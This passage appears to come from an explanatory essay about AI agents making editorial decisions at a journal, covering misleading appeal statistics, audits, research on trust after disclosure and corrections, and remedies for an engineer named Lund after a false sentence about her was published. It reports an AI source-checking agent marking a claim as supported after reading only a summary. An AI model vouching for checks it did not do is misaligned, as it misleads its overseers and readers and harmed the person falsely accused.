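Suppose AI agents make 1,000 editorial decisions and get 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. People appeal 50 of the decisions, including ten of the wrong ones. An appeal body that never makes a mistake will overturn those ten, or 20% of the appeals. A critic who quoted 20% as the agents' error rate would make it look four times as high as it is. The institution could also mislead people by announcing that it had overturned only ten decisions in 1,000, because that leaves out the 40 mistakes nobody appealed.

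The overturn rate depends on who appeals. If the 40 people with hopeless cases had not appealed, the rate would have been 100%, even though the agents had made the same mistakes. A fee for appeals could deter such people and make the agents suddenly seem much worse.

The rate is not a good measure of the appeal body either. A careless body might correct only eight of the ten wrong decisions and overturn two of the 40 correct ones. It would still overturn ten of the 50 appeals, so its published rate would be the same 20%.

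Wrongful acceptances make the problem worse because often nobody appeals them. An author whose bad paper gets in has no reason to complain, and readers may not notice the mistake. If 30 of the 50 errors were wrongful acceptances, all ten successful appeals might come from the 20 authors whom the agents wrongly rejected. The appeals would then contain no information about the 30 wrongful acceptances. Lund's case is an exception, since a false sentence about a named person harms someone who can object, but even she heard about it by chance.

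To estimate the error rate, the institution has to audit decisions that nobody appealed. If it checked 100 of the 950 at random and found four errors, it would estimate 38 errors among the 950, and 48 in total after adding the ten from appeals. That is close to the true figure of 50, but with such a small sample the plausible range is wide, from about 20 wrong decisions to just over 100.

### What disclosure and corrections do to trust

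An institution may worry that admitting to AI use or to mistakes will drive readers away. The evidence suggests that the worry is reasonable.

In Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon's survey experiment, *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2025), people trusted news less when a label identified it as AI-generated, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. Listing the article's sources largely removed the effect. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) found a similar loss of trust outside journalism. In its 13 experiments, people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who did not mention it. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use.

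The penalty probably depends on what readers think the AI replaced. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, a survey in six countries, 62% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by humans and 12% with news made entirely by AI. Comfort with mixed arrangements fell in between. But surveys and short experiments measure first reactions, and readers who see a label every day may stop noticing it.

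*The Corrections Dilemma*, a 2023 experiment by Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, found that corrections made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet that published the corrections. The experiment tested ordinary news corrections, so the loss of trust could be larger when an outlet admits that an AI agent approved the error.

The company should still publish a correction. Trust in *Structures in Service* was too high on the morning after publication, when Lund's client believed what it had printed. If a correction makes readers more cautious about the journal's source checks, they are responding correctly to the evidence. The company also has a selfish reason to speak first, because Lund knows about the error and can expose it. The correction should name the document that settles the question, because the finding about source lists suggests readers respond well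 to something they can check.

### What Hanne Lund can demand

Lund should write to the company by name and ask for a reply from a person. She can ask it to do the following:

- remove the false sentence now and publish a correction;
- explain who and what approved the sentence, including any earlier tests of the source checker;
- have someone outside the company decide anything it disputes;
- compensate her for the postponed contract, with a defamation claim as the alternative if it refuses.

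The GDPR may strengthen her position, because it lets people request a copy of their personal data and ask for errors in it to be corrected. She might obtain the source checker's verdict and the alert about her, though national exemptions for journalism or academic work could block both requests. Her data would not include the January test, because its 40 articles had nothing to do with her. She would have to ask for the test separately, and without a lawsuit the company could refuse.

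She can ask the author to confirm in writing that he relied on old notes and that the claim is false. That might be the quickest document to get for her client. The overseer and the model provider probably owe her nothing directly.

The journal does not need to withdraw the article if the rest is sound. Publishing ethics guidance generally reserves retraction for work whose findings are unreliable, and one false sentence about who approved a bearing does not affect the engineering analysis. The company should first check the author's other claims about people, since he may have taken those from the same notes.

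A full correction would contain:

- **The error and the truth.** The article said that Lund approved the bearing design after a warning. She did not. Page 41 of the inquiry's report names someone else, and she had left the project seven months earlier. The notice can cite the page without repeating the other engineer's name, which readers do not need in order to clear hers.
- **The dates.** Readers who saw the article need to know when the sentence was online.
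- **The cause.** The author did not reopen the report. An AI agent marked the claim as supported after reading only a summary, and the company had known since January that it sometimes did this.
- **The person who answers.** A named member of the company signs the notice and gives an address for questions.
- **The repair.** The company says what it has done about the source checker, such as suspending it, and whether it has re-examined earlier articles that the agent approved in the same way.

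The corrected article should carry the notice at the top. The company should keep the original version in its records as evidence, but take it off the public site so that search engines stop finding the accusation.

Few people who read the false sentence will come back to look for a correction. The company can email subscribers who received the article, register the correction with Crossref so that databases can display it, and ask search engines to refresh their copies. Törnberg proposes linking corrections to later work that depends on the contested finding. Agents could do this well, because searching for citations is tedious and the results are easy to check. Any journal or reference work that repeated the claim about Lund should get a message identifying the false sentence and the page that disproves it.

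At least one reader acted on the error. If Lund agrees, the company should write to her client the same day, say plainly that the claim was false, and attach page 41.
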